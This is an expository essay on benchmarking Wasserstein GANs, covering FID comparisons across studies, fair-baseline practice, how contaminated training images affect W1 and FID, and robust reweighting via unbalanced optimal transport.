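Finally, researchers choose which version of a model to score. A GAN's FID rises and falls during training, so the best checkpoint always scores at least as well as the last one. Diffusion models also have a guidance setting, which controls how strongly each image is pushed towards the requested class. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) tested the RAE model on ImageNet and got an FID of 2.61 at its usual guidance of 1.42, but 11.60 at a guidance of 7, a common value in text-to-image systems.

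### The Wasserstein GAN's record

The fairest early test of the Wasserstein GAN came from Lucic and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain. They compared seven GAN losses using the same generator design and, for all but one loss, the same second network. For each loss and dataset they tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and similar values, and computed the FID every five passes through the data from 10,000 generated and 10,000 test images. They kept the best checkpoint, then retrained the winning setting 50 times with different random starts. Their averages, leaving out failed runs, include:

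| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN, stronger generator loss | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN, weight clipping | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN, gradient penalty | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |

Of these three, the gradient penalty was clearly best on faces and clearly worst on digits, while on CIFAR-10 all three were within a few points. The researchers concluded that most losses reach similar scores given enough tuning. That is a little too strong for CelebA, where the penalty beat the ordinary GAN by 25 points, far more than the spread between runs. They also note that using one modest architecture may hide differences that would appear in larger networks.

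Architecture and implementation matter more than the choice between clipping and the penalty, judging by the CIFAR-10 scores that different groups have reported. *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) still lists Wasserstein GANs among its baselines:

| Source | Weight clipping | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lucic and colleagues | 55.2 | 55.8 |
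| *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* | 55.90 | 40.20 |
| Kang and colleagues, benchmark | 107.68 | 53.98 |
| Kang and colleagues, check against original papers | – | 36.84 |
| *Whitening and Coloring batch transform for GANs* | – | 20.4 |

The 20.4 comes from a residual network (a deep network whose layers add corrections to their input) with improved normalisation in the generator. Its critic still uses the gradient penalty, so a Wasserstein GAN can score 20 or 56 depending mostly on parts of the setup other than the loss. One software library produced both 53.98 and 36.84. The 40.20 in the 2022 table matches the figure Miyato and colleagues published four years earlier and was probably copied from there. When a new method beats a copied score, the improvement may come from newer software.

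None of these scores measures how many kinds of picture the generator can make. Stacked MNIST tests this by placing a digit in each of an image's three colour channels, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty produced 959 of the 1,000, compared with 940 for StyleGAN2 and 99 for an early convolutional GAN. But it produced them less evenly than StyleGAN2, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the even distribution of 0.73 against 0.42.

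### What the best models score now

Huang and colleagues designed R3GAN as a modern GAN baseline without the many special tricks that GANs had accumulated. Its critic judges each generated image relative to a real one, which discourages mode collapse. They also replaced the Wasserstein GAN's penalty. When the generator is perfect, the critic should be flat so that it doesn't push the generator anywhere. The Wasserstein penalty still pushes the critic's slope towards 1, and an earlier proof shows that training then may not converge. R3GAN instead penalises any slope, on both real and generated images.

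The work also shows that the loss can matter much less than the networks. The starting point, StyleGAN2, had an FID of 7.52 on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, at 256 pixels. Removing its tricks raised the score to 12.46, and the new loss lowered it only to 11.65. Modern network designs of roughly the same size brought it down to 7.05. Longer training with tuned settings gave 2.75, compared with 3.78 for a fully trained StyleGAN2. The new loss may have contributed more than that 0.8-point drop, because the researchers say its stability allowed them to change the networks.

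The scores of diffusion models and their relatives, flow models, depend on how many times they pass an image through the network. One CIFAR-10 model in *Guidance Without Labels* (2026) goes from an FID of 151.33 with the fewest steps to 2.95 with the most. One-step models aim for the same quality in a single pass, as a GAN does. Shlenskii, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *Midpoint Generative Models*, train one with a critic, though theirs outputs a whole direction of change for each image instead of a score. The CIFAR-10 results compare as follows:

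| Model | FID | How it was trained and scored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN | 55.2 | no labels, 1 pass, 10,000 images, test set | Lucic and colleagues |
| DDPM, a 2020 diffusion model | 3.21 | 1,000 passes | Huang and colleagues |
| Flow model | 2.95 | largest number of steps, 50,000 images, training set | *Guidance Without Labels* |
| Midpoint model | 2.27 | no labels, 1 pass, 50,000 images, starts from a partly trained diffusion model | Shlenskii and colleagues |
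| R3GAN | 1.96 | class labels, 1 pass, 50,000 images | Huang and colleagues |
| SiD | 1.92 | no labels, 1 pass, learns from a finished diffusion model | Shlenskii and colleagues |
| StyleGAN-XL | 1.85 | class labels, 1 pass, discriminator uses an ImageNet classifier | Huang and colleagues |

The order of the last four rows means little. Labels usually make the task easier, and SiD learned from a strong teacher model. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator contains a network trained on ImageNet, like the one used to compute the FID. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this overlap lowers the FID without making pictures look better to people.

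The difference between 55 and 2 is far too large to be an artefact of scoring, since using 10,000 images adds only a few points of extra bias. But the difference reflects nine years of better networks, more computation and better training methods, as well as any change of loss. For example, the midpoint model scores 34.02 when trained from scratch, about as well as a good Wasserstein GAN. The same method scores 2.34 after a warm-up as a diffusion model on 50 million images, a quarter of a standard diffusion training run.

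On faces, Huang and colleagues report an FID of 1.95 for R3GAN at 64 pixels, against 2.39 for EDM, a strong diffusion model that uses 79 passes and a generator more than twice as large. These scores are on FFHQ, so they can't be compared directly with the Wasserstein GAN's 30.0 on CelebA. Kang and colleagues say that Wasserstein GANs and similar models did not succeed on data at the scale of ImageNet. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, *CrossFlow* (2026) reaches 1.62 with a one-step model, better than the 2.06 and 2.27 of diffusion models that take 250 steps. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reaches 1.29 from 50,000 images, using a pretrained feature encoder. The "Wasserstein" in its title refers to transport between distributions, and the model is not a Wasserstein GAN.

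### A comparison that stops too early

Weak comparisons with the baseline still appear. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Wasserstein Quaternion Generative Adversarial Network for Color Image Generation*, propose a Wasserstein GAN built on quaternions, numbers with four parts that can hold a pixel's red, green and blue values together. They extend Kantorovich's duality to such numbers and then compare their model with a Wasserstein GAN, an ordinary GAN, an earlier quaternion GAN and DDPM. The datasets are CelebA and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On SVHN the FIDs include:

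| Iteration | Quaternion Wasserstein GAN | Wasserstein GAN | DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 355.7 | 477.9 | 915.0 |
| 4,000 | 372.6 | 412.0 | 827.7 |
| 10,000 | 357.2 | 387.1 | 453.4 |
| 14,000 | 360.3 | 376.1 | 345.1 |
| 18,000 | 338.5 | 361.5 | 287.9 |
| 20,000 | 316.0 | 362.5 | 334.0 |

A diffusion model with an FID above 800 has barely begun to learn. Each iteration uses 64 images, so after 4,000 iterations DDPM had gone through the 73,257 training images about three and a half times. Even the full 20,000 iterations use only 1.28 million images, less than a hundredth of the 200 million in a standard CIFAR-10 diffusion run. The researchers trained on a personal computer with an 8-gigabyte graphics card and say they scored only the first 20,000 iterations because the Inception network takes up part of the card's memory. The limit is understandable, but it restricts what readers can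 conclude from the table.

The table shows that the quaternion model moves away from noise sooner than the others, but not which model ends up better. The comparison with the plain Wasserstein GAN is reasonably controlled, because all the GANs share one architecture apart from the type of convolution and the loss. The quaternion model has the lowest FID at five of the ten checkpoints, DDPM at three in a row (14,000, 16,000 and 18,000), and the plain Wasserstein GAN at two. Scores also vary between checkpoints by more than the gaps between models. The earlier quaternion GAN, for example, went from 337.9 to 424.0 and back to 324.0 over the last three checkpoints. Jia and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs or how many images they scored.

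Every SVHN score in the table is above 285, and the CelebA scores are even worse. The plain Wasserstein GAN has an FID of 570 on CelebA at 20,000 iterations, while Lucic and colleagues got 41.3 with a clipped Wasserstein GAN after 40 passes through the data. The image sizes and scoring may differ, but not by enough to explain a factor of 14.

Jia and colleagues also report that after 50,000 iterations on face images, their model leads the plain Wasserstein GAN by 20.1 points and the quaternion GAN by 12.3, but they do not give the scores themselves. At 20,000 iterations the leads on CelebA were 90 and 330 points. If these figures are comparable, most of the advantage disappears with longer training, as one would expect of a method that learns faster at first.

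### Criticisms of FID and the proposed substitutes

FID cannot detect copying. Lucic and colleagues point out that a "memory GAN" that stored the training images and reproduced them would get an excellent score. FID also combines two kinds of failure, unrealistic images and missing variety, in a single score, so many papers add precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images whose features fall inside a ball around at least one real image, where each ball reaches to that image's k-th nearest real neighbour. Recall swaps the two sets and measures how much of the real data the generator covers.

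Precision and recall sometimes rank models differently from FID. Huang and colleagues report that R3GAN has a recall of 0.57 on CIFAR-10, while StyleGAN-XL has a lower FID but a recall of only 0.47. The one-step model in *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) has a precision of 0.91 on CIFAR-10, against 0.70 for the next best method, and a recall of 0.80 against 0.60, yet its FID is only competitive.

Precision can be misleading when the reference set includes bad images. An outlier is far from its neighbours, so its ball is very large, and poor generated images can fall inside it and count as precise. Kang and colleagues describe a substitute, density, which counts how many balls contain each generated image, not just whether any does. A companion measure, coverage, is the share of real images whose own ball contains at least one generated image.

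FID also doesn't measure whether an image shows what the user asked for. On a subset of hard ImageNet classes, Kang and colleagues found that ContraGAN had a better FID than BigGAN (21.14 against 24.40). But a classifier recognized the requested class in 2.6% of ContraGAN's images and 23.7% of BigGAN's.

FID can also fail when somebody designs images to fool the Inception network. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) reports that changing each pixel of the ImageNet photographs by at most 0.01 can raise the FID between the originals and the altered copies to about 7,900. Its attack also produced images of random noise with an FID of 1.05, lower than the scores of the best ImageNet generators above. A generator is unlikely to produce such patterns by accident, so this doesn't invalidate ordinary comparisons. But tiny pixel changes can shift the score by an amount unrelated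 to what a person sees, which is a concern for studies of noisy training images, where the generator may reproduce a faint grain.

R-FID, proposed in the same study, keeps the FID formula but takes features from a network trained to resist such changes. It is less affected by pixel changes than FID and better at telling generated images from real ones. Other proposals replace the Inception features with those of SwAV or of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The recent papers above still use FID.

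*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* divides FID by the square of the CLIP score, which measures how well each picture matches its class name, or by the square of a score that predicts human preference. The motivation is sound, because some one-step models have low FIDs but visibly distort faces and fine details, while Stable Diffusion 3.5, a large text-to-image system, has a high FID but makes coherent pictures.

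Dividing FID by a CLIP or preference score hardly helps, because those scores differ so little between models. iMF, which produces distorted images, has an FID of 3.85 against 20.14 for Stable Diffusion, a ratio of 5.2. The adjusted scores still favour iMF by factors of 4.6 and 4.4. Stable Diffusion scores worse partly because it was not trained specifically on ImageNet, so its pictures differ from ImageNet's in style, and the division can't correct for that.

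### Using the baseline fairly

A fair comparison starts with retraining the Wasserstein GAN with the same generator, critic and data preparation as the new method, and stating whether it uses clipping or the gradient penalty. *Virtual Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) does this, comparing a gradient-penalty baseline with a generator that has several internal paths but the same loss and no extra parameters. On a set of cartoon faces, the baseline scored 12.82, while the new generator's scores ranged from 13.06 with two paths to 9.57 with 32. The paper does not rank the method against other GANs, on the grounds that differences in loss, network type and size would make such a ranking meaningless.

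A fair comparison also requires tuning both methods equally. Lucic and colleagues found that a heavily tuned method can beat a better one that was tuned little, and that with little tuning no comparison between their models was statistically significant. They recommend reporting how the best score changes with the number of settings tried. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) does this by simulating a user who tries published settings first and then explores new ones. It repeats the simulation 1,000 times and averages the best scores. The study found that the gradient penalty sometimes helps, but that its extra setting means tuning takes more computation. At the least, researchers should train both models until their scores level off and report the mean and spread over several random starts.

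Both models should be scored with the same code, number of images and reference set. Kang and colleagues also recommend reporting measures of realism and variety alongside FID, as well as the software versions used. Under these conditions, beating a Wasserstein GAN is good evidence that a change to its loss or critic helps. Claiming better images in general also requires a comparison with a strong modern model, such as R3GAN or a fully trained diffusion model.

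When the training images are corrupted, FID has to be computed against clean reference images. If the reference set contains the same corrupted images as the training set, a generator that copies them gets a better FID than one that leaves them out. Each method also needs a score after training on clean data, because a new method may be a better generator without being more robust to corruption.

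## What does a Wasserstein GAN learn when some of its training images are wrong?

A Wasserstein GAN learns to reproduce the wrong images in roughly the proportion they occur in the training set. If one training image in twenty is a picture of static, about one generated image in twenty will be too, and the FID against clean images will rise. The standard objective does not distinguish rare images that belong in the data from images included by mistake.

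### Ways for a training image to be wrong

The simplest fault is a foreign image, one that comes from a different source than the rest, such as a photograph in a folder of sketches. Researchers usually create this fault themselves by mixing MNIST digits or pictures of random static into CIFAR-10, so that they know exactly which images are wrong.

A degraded copy is a proper image with blur, grain or a missing patch. The damage may affect a few images or the whole collection, for instance when one poor camera took every picture.

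Wrong labels matter only if the generator takes a label as input. A truck labelled as a cat is then a wrong example of a cat, even if the picture itself is good. FID can miss the resulting errors entirely. If a generator produces some trucks for the label "cat" and equally many cats for the label "truck", its overall collection of images is the same as if it had matched every label, and so is its score.

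Finally, someone may tamper with the data on purpose. They can look at the images, choose which ones to replace, and plant images that resemble one another.

Statisticians mostly describe wrong data with a model that Huber proposed in 1964. Each training image has a probability 1 − ε of coming from the clean distribution P and a probability ε of coming from some other distribution Q, so the data follow

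(1 − ε)P + εQ

Q can be anything, including static, digits or blurred copies of the clean images. For example, *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2021) uses MNIST digits as P, random noise as Q and an ε of 0.2. But Huber contamination only adds bad images, so the good ones remain a fair sample of P. Q also does not depend on which images are in the sample.

Adversarial contamination drops both restrictions. In the follow-up paper, *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (2023), an adversary inspects the n clean images and may change up to εn of them in any way. The adversary can therefore remove clean images as well as add corrupted ones. If 5% of the faces in a collection wear spectacles, an adversary with ε = 5% can replace all of those images, and no training method can then learn from the data that some people wear spectacles. *Deconstructing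 Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes an intermediate case, the "oblivious adversary", who can delete as well as add but does not see the sample. *Distribution Estimation of Contaminated Data via DNN-based MoM-GANs* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the clean images are independent draws from P and assumes nothing about the outliers.

These models don't suit a collection in which every image is slightly wrong, because ε would then be 1. Liu and Loh (2021), in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, instead let every image change but limit W1 between the clean and the corrupted distributions to some amount δ. (Xie and colleagues describe this work as using Huber's model, but Liu and Loh present theirs as an alternative to it.)

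### How much damage the experiments found

Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020), in *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They replaced a growing share of the 50,000 training images with either MNIST digits or uniform noise (images of random pixels). They then trained Wasserstein GANs with the gradient penalty, using either a small convolutional network or a residual one, and computed the FID of 50,000 generated images against clean CIFAR-10. The FID rose with the share of outliers of either kind, and the models trained with MNIST outliers generated digits as well as photographs.

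Most of these results are shown as curves, but one table on the digit experiment lists an FID of 37.5 with the proposed remedy, a reweighting of the training images, switched off. On clean data, the same kind of model scored 28.46 with the convolutional network and 21.73 with the residual one. The digits therefore raised the FID by roughly 9 or 16 points, depending on which network was used. The table doesn't specify the network or the share of digits.

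*Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* uses code from Balaji and colleagues to train an unmodified Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10 with 5% uniform noise. The GAN's FID against clean images was 59.19 after 20,000 batches, 39.08 after 60,000 and 31.40 after 100,000, so it clearly still learns, and it was still improving at the end. The effect of the noise is harder to judge because the comparison doesn't include the same model trained on clean images. Using a clean result from Balaji and colleagues instead is risky, because the later experiments gave lower FIDs than the published ones even with the same code and settings.

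*When OT meets MoM* (2020) reports that a Wasserstein GAN reproduced noise even after training on CIFAR-10 with only 1.5% outliers. At that rate, a batch of 64 images contains about one outlier on average, and more than a third of batches contain none. A second test used five classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, as clean data and sandals as outliers. The Wasserstein GAN's FID was 13.8, only slightly worse than the 13.2 of a more robust version.

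FID cannot show whether a worse score comes from a few foreign pictures or from slightly worse pictures throughout. Counting the wrong pictures in the output is a more direct test. *Inference via robust optimal transportation* (2023) uses photographic negatives as outliers and a classifier to count them among the generated images. With no outliers in the training data, the classifier found no negatives. With 3,000 it labelled 5.9% of the output as negatives, and with 6,000 it labelled 11.0%. If the training set held about 60,000 images, like the classifier's set of normal images, the outliers made up about 5% and 10% of it, so the generator reproduced them roughly in proportion.

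A similar count by Balaji and colleagues concerns images that nobody would call wrong. They trained a GAN without their remedy on versions of CelebA with different shares of men, and used a classifier to estimate the share of men among the generated faces:

| Men in the training data | Men in the generated images |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% |
| 5% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 21.3% |

The excess at the top of the table may come from the classifier. If it mistook 3% of women for men, it would turn a true share of 2% men into about 5%. Either way, the model didn't drop a group that made up 2% of its data. That is desirable for men in a collection of faces but not for digits in a collection of photographs, and the objective doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

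### Why a few bad images change W1 so much

Suppose a generator reproduces the clean distribution P perfectly while the training data follow (1 − ε)P + εQ. For any critic, the average score of the data minus the average score of the generated images equals ε times the gap between Q and P, because the shared part cancels. The largest such gap over 1-Lipschitz critics is therefore

W1((1 − ε)P + εQ, P) = ε × W1(Q, P)

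If Q lies at a distance of about R from the clean data, the bad images add about εR to W1. For example, if the clean data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 5% of the training data lies at 10, the W1 between a perfect generator of clean data and the training data is 0.5. If that 5% lies at 100 instead, W1 is 5. Nietert and colleagues note that W1 grows without limit as an outlier moves away, however small ε is. Balaji and colleagues trace this to the rule that a transport plan must deliver the same weight to every training image, even one far from the others.

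If pixels run from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 pictures can be at most about 55 apart, the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one. Judging from CIFAR-10's average brightness and contrast, a typical photograph is about 21 from a picture of uniform noise and about 20 from another photograph. So if 5% of the training images are noise, they add about 1 to W1. The noise pictures are also hardly farther from a randomly chosen photograph than other photographs are, although any viewer would spot them at once.

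Faint grain on every photograph gives about the same W1, because random changes with a standard deviation of 0.02 per pixel value move each picture by about 1.1. The Wasserstein objective suits this kind of corruption because if the corrupted data lie within δ of the clean distribution, a generator that matches them does too. Liu and Loh study this setting and prove that estimators based on Wasserstein GANs reach the best possible error rates for several such problems, including estimating the mean or covariance of Gaussian data. Under Huber contamination, δ can't be bounded in advance because it depends on how far away the outliers are.

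### A distorted distance need not mean a distorted model

So far the generator has been fixed. Training changes it, and how much the outliers then matter depends on what the generator can produce.

Suppose the generator can only output a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable centre θ. As before, 95% of the data follow a standard bell curve and 5% sit at a point far to the right. On a line, W1 is the area between the two cumulative curves. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x. To the left of the outliers, the data's cumulative curve is 0.95Φ(x) and the model's is Φ(x − θ).

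Moving the model slightly to the right lowers its cumulative curve. This shrinks the area wherever the model's curve is above the data's and enlarges it wherever the model's curve is below. The two effects balance when half of the model's output lies on each side of the point where the curves cross, so they must cross at the model's own centre, θ. Setting the two curves equal there gives

0.95 × Φ(θ) = Φ(0) = 0.5

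so Φ(θ) is about 0.526 and θ is about 0.066. The position of the outliers has dropped out of the equation. Whether they are at 10 or at 100, the fitted curve moves by only 0.066, although the W1 left over after fitting is 0.46 in the first case and 4.96 in the second. The distance is badly distorted and the model barely is.

*Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* concludes that a 1-Lipschitz critic caps the influence of distant outliers, because it limits the gradient that any one data point can contribute. But the paper's method estimates a set of weights, and its conclusion does not carry over to a generator that can produce almost any image.

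A generator that can put part of its output elsewhere can place 95% on the bell curve and 5% on the far point, which brings W1 to 0, just as a flexible generator earlier reproduced the 9 among the numbers 1, 2 and 9. Leaving out the outliers would raise W1 to 0.5 if they are at 10 and to 5 if they are at 100. So the farther away the outliers are, the more this generator reduces W1 by copying them, whereas their distance made no difference to the restricted model. A neural network's output changes continuously with its random input, so it can't jump from one group to the other, but it can cross the gap over such a narrow range of inputs that hardly any pictures land in between.

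An image generator with millions of weights is much closer to the flexible model than to the single bell curve. This is consistent with the experiments above, in which the unmodified models still generated photographs, along with some digits, noise or negatives.

### The effect on FID

The copied outliers then show up in the FID, which compares means and spreads. Take a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and let a share ε of the generated images come from an equally wide bell curve 10 standard deviations away. With ε = 5%, the mean of the generated images is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 2.40. The FID is 0.5² + 1.40², or about 2.2. Other shares give:

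| Share of copied outliers | W1 to the clean distribution | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 13.8 |

W1 grows in proportion to the share of outliers, and the FID grows faster. The distance of the outliers matters even more. When 5% of the data are outliers, moving them from 10 standard deviations to 5 lowers the FID from 2.2 to 0.29. The restricted model that moved by 0.066 would have an FID of 0.004 after training on the same contaminated data.

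Real FID scores combine 2,048 features, so these figures can't predict the 37.5 above. A useful check is to mix the outliers into real clean images in the same proportion and compute the FID of the mixture. A model that copied its training data perfectly would get this score, and any excess over it comes from other defects in the generated images.

### Would another loss avoid the problem?

Any distance between distributions that is zero only when they are identical is minimised by an exact copy of the training data, outliers included. If the generator can produce that copy, the minimum is therefore the same for W1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the ordinary GAN, and maximum likelihood. Contamination also harms diffusion models. In *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026), a diffusion model trained on MNIST with 15% contamination had an FID three to four times as high as one trained on filtered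 data.

When the generator can't copy the outliers, however, the choice of distance matters a great deal. The bell curve with an adjustable centre shows how much. Total variation, in the table below, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The entries are the fitted centres for 5% of outliers, and the correct answer is 0:

| Outliers at | Maximum likelihood | Squared-distance transport | W1 | Total variation |
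|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.066 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.066 | 0 |

Maximum likelihood and squared-distance transport both fit the mean of all the data, which a single group of outliers can shift by any amount if it is far enough away. A model fitted with total variation ignores the outliers completely. Leaving them out gives a total variation of 0.05 wherever they are, so the model gains nothing by moving towards them. Similarly, leaving out 5% of far outliers gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.018 at any distance, compared with a maximum of 0.69. This flatness, which made the divergence a poor guide for two separate line segments, is an advantage here.

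Squared distances behave badly in practice. *Conditional Unbalanced Optimal Transport Maps* (2026) tests a generator based on squared-distance transport, using points arranged in circles with 1% outliers. The generator's error against the clean points rose sharply as the outliers moved away, and it failed to recover the circles when the outliers were at a distance of 3 to 4 from the origin. Part of the rise comes from the error measure, which also squares distances and so would be higher even for a faithful copy of the corrupted data when the outliers are further away. The measure does not explain the failure to recover the circles.

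*Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proved that the ordinary GAN keeps this resistance to outliers when it is trained on a finite sample. The generator outputs a Gaussian distribution with an adjustable centre in p dimensions, and the n training points follow Huber's model with an arbitrary Q. If the discriminator has a suitable hidden layer, the squared error of the fitted centre is at most a constant times p/n or ε², whichever is larger. No method can improve on this bound except in the constant. The classical estimator with the same guarantee, Tukey's median, takes exponentially longer to compute as the dimension grows.

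Their small experiment shows why the discriminator matters. They drew 80% of the data from a bell curve centred at 1 and 20% from one centred at t. With a discriminator that had no hidden layer, the fitted centre was always close to 0.8 + 0.2t, the mean of all the data. With one hidden layer, it stayed close to 1, rising slightly for moderate t and returning towards 1 as the outliers moved further away. The most harmful outliers were therefore those close enough to the clean data to be mistaken for it. A discriminator without a hidden layer can compare only averages, like the straight-line critic described earlier, so the small shift of 0.066 also depends on a flexible critic.

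By the calculation above, minimising W1 with a perfect critic would put the centre at about 1.32 in this experiment once the outliers are far away. This estimate is much better than the mean but worse than the ordinary GAN's, and the error never goes away. Liu and Loh report a 2020 proof by Wu and colleagues that an estimator based on a Wasserstein GAN is not optimal for finding a centre under Huber contamination.

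Gao and colleagues proved the same error bound for a GAN built on total variation, but it often trained badly when the outliers were far away. With 20% of the data centred at 10, the discriminator got stuck in a local optimum and kept pushing the generator's centre in the wrong direction, even from a good starting point. The ordinary GAN loss avoided this problem.

These results don't justify replacing the Wasserstein loss with an ordinary GAN loss whenever the data are dirty, because they all assume a generator that can only move or reshape one simple distribution. With a more flexible generator, a GAN trained with the hinge loss can still learn to produce outliers. *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (2021) shows that, with a sufficiently flexible discriminator, training with the hinge loss amounts to minimising total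 variation, and that the resulting error for a Gaussian model is of order ε for any Q. Balaji and colleagues trained a GAN with this loss and spectral normalisation on the sketches in DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. The sketch folder already contains many pictures that are not sketches, and their unmodified model generated some non-sketch images. Spectral normalisation restricts the discriminator, so the match with total variation is only approximate, but the main difference from the theory is that this generator was able to draw the stray images.

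It is less clear whether a Wasserstein GAN copies outliers more readily than an ordinary GAN. It might, because the penalty for leaving outliers out grows with their distance under W1 but levels off under the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Wasserstein GANs also tend to cover more of their data, as the Stacked MNIST counts suggested, while a model with mode collapse may miss the outliers along with much that it should have learned. But Balaji and colleagues tested the Wasserstein loss on CIFAR-10 and the hinge loss on sketches, so their results do not compare the two losses.

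A flexible generator can learn to reproduce corrupted images even when the objective is designed to ignore outliers. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* modifies W1 so that a share ε of the training data can go unmatched without penalty. The modified distance is then zero for a generator that produces only clean images, but also for one that reproduces all the training data. If the network can represent both solutions, the objective doesn't favour the clean one, and the paper leaves open why training tends to find it anyway.

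## Can training give suspect images less weight?

Training can give suspect images less weight when they look very different from the rest. In the best-known method, a third network learns a weight for every training image while the generator and critic train. On CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits mixed in, this method lowered the FID from 37.5 to 29.9. However, a rare but genuine image can also get a low weight because it looks different from the rest.

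### Transport with unfilled orders

An ordinary transport plan has to deliver exactly what every factory ordered, so it must serve an outlier however far away it is. Unbalanced optimal transport lets the plan collect and deliver other amounts, for a fee. If P̃ and Q̃ are the amounts the plan actually collects and delivers, it minimises

cost of moving P̃ to Q̃ + D(P̃‖P) + D(Q̃‖Q)

where D is a divergence that grows as the amounts depart from the original distributions P and Q. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2015) is an early treatment, in which mass can also change on the way. The textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the change as allowing mass to appear and disappear as well as move.

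A small calculation shows how the fee deals with outliers. Suppose a generator reproduces the clean data perfectly and a share ε of the training data lies at a distance d. The fee is the chi-squared divergence, the average of ½(w − 1)², where w is an image's new weight relative to its old one. If the plan serves a share β of outliers instead of ε, the total cost is

βd + (β − ε)² / (2ε(1 − ε))

The β that minimises the cost is ε − dε(1 − ε), or 0 if that is negative. For ε = 5%, the plan therefore drops the outliers completely once d exceeds about 1.05, and its penalty then stays fixed at 0.026. The ordinary plan's cost keeps growing with the distance. The threshold depends on the units of distance, so the penalty has to suit the scale of the data.

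Balaji and colleagues first tried to train a GAN on the dual of this problem, which has two scoring functions, φ for real images and ψ for generated ones. With the chi-squared fee it maximises E[φ(x)] + E[ψ(y)] under the condition that, for every pair of a real image x and a generated image y,

2 − √(1 − 2φ(x)) − √(1 − 2ψ(y)) ≤ ‖x − y‖

and that neither function exceeds ½. Unlike in the dual of W1, one function cannot do the work of both, so they trained two networks and added a penalty for pairs that broke the condition. On CIFAR-10 the loss stayed flat and the generator produced noise, even after they had tried a range of settings. They put this down partly to having two scoring networks, which had caused trouble in earlier GANs too.

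### A weight for every image

Balaji and colleagues then replaced the fee with a limit. Their robust Wasserstein GAN may reweight the training data in any way whose divergence from the original data stays within a budget ρ, and the generator has to match the reweighted data:

min over P̃ with D(P̃‖P) ≤ ρ of W1(P̃, Pθ)

For any fixed reweighting, this is an ordinary W1 distance, so Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality applies and one critic is enough. If W(x) is the factor by which the weight of image x changes, the objective becomes

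min over θ and W, max over 1-Lipschitz f: E[W(x) f(x)] − E[f(gθ(z))]

with W(x) ≥ 0, E[W(x)] = 1 and E[(W(x) − 1)²] ≤ 2ρ

In this method, only the training images' weights can change. Every generated image keeps its full weight, so that the generator's bad images still count in the loss.

W is a small convolutional network with four layers. Its last step sets negative outputs to 0, and the training code rescales the weights in each batch so that they average 1. A penalty of 1,000 times any excess over the budget enforces the third condition. The weight network and the generator each take one step for every five steps of the critic, and the gradient penalty is unchanged.

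The critic tries to widen the gap between the weighted real scores and the generated scores, while the weight network tries to narrow it. The weight network does so by taking weight away from the real images with the highest scores, which tend to be those farthest from anything the generator makes. For a fixed critic one can solve for the best weights. As long as none of them would be negative, they are

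W(x) = 1 − √(2ρ) × (f(x) − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

If ρ = 0.026 and 5% of the images are outliers that all score 1 while the others score 0, the outliers are 4.36 standard deviations above the mean and their weight is 0. Scoring outliers highly then no longer improves the critic's objective, so the generator is no longer trained to imitate them.

Balaji and colleagues do not weight the gradient penalty, so outliers still affect the critic's slope. Their experiments suggest that the method works despite this.

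They also describe a version without a weight network, which solves directly for one weight per training image but is slow for large collections. When they adapted image classifiers to new kinds of picture, using batches of only about 28 images, the weight network did worse than the direct solution, presumably because making the weights average 1 within every batch is a poor approximation when batches are so small.

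### Setting the budget

The ideal weights are 0 for outliers and 1/(1 − ε) for everything else, which average 1. Their average squared departure from 1 is

ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × (ε/(1 − ε))² = ε/(1 − ε)

This must be at most 2ρ, so the smallest sufficient budget is ρ = ε/(2(1 − ε)), about 0.026 for 5% outliers and 0.056 for 10%. Balaji and colleagues recommend the same value, though one line of their derivation omits the factor of ½. Conversely, a budget of ρ is enough to remove a share 2ρ/(1 + 2ρ) of the data completely.

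Their main theorem bounds how much the outliers can inflate the distance. Let k be the distance from the outliers to the clean data, divided by the distance from the generated images to the clean data, and assume it is at least 1. The robust distance between the contaminated data and the generated images is then at most

max(1, 1 + kε − k√(2ρε(1 − ε))) × W1(clean data, generated images)

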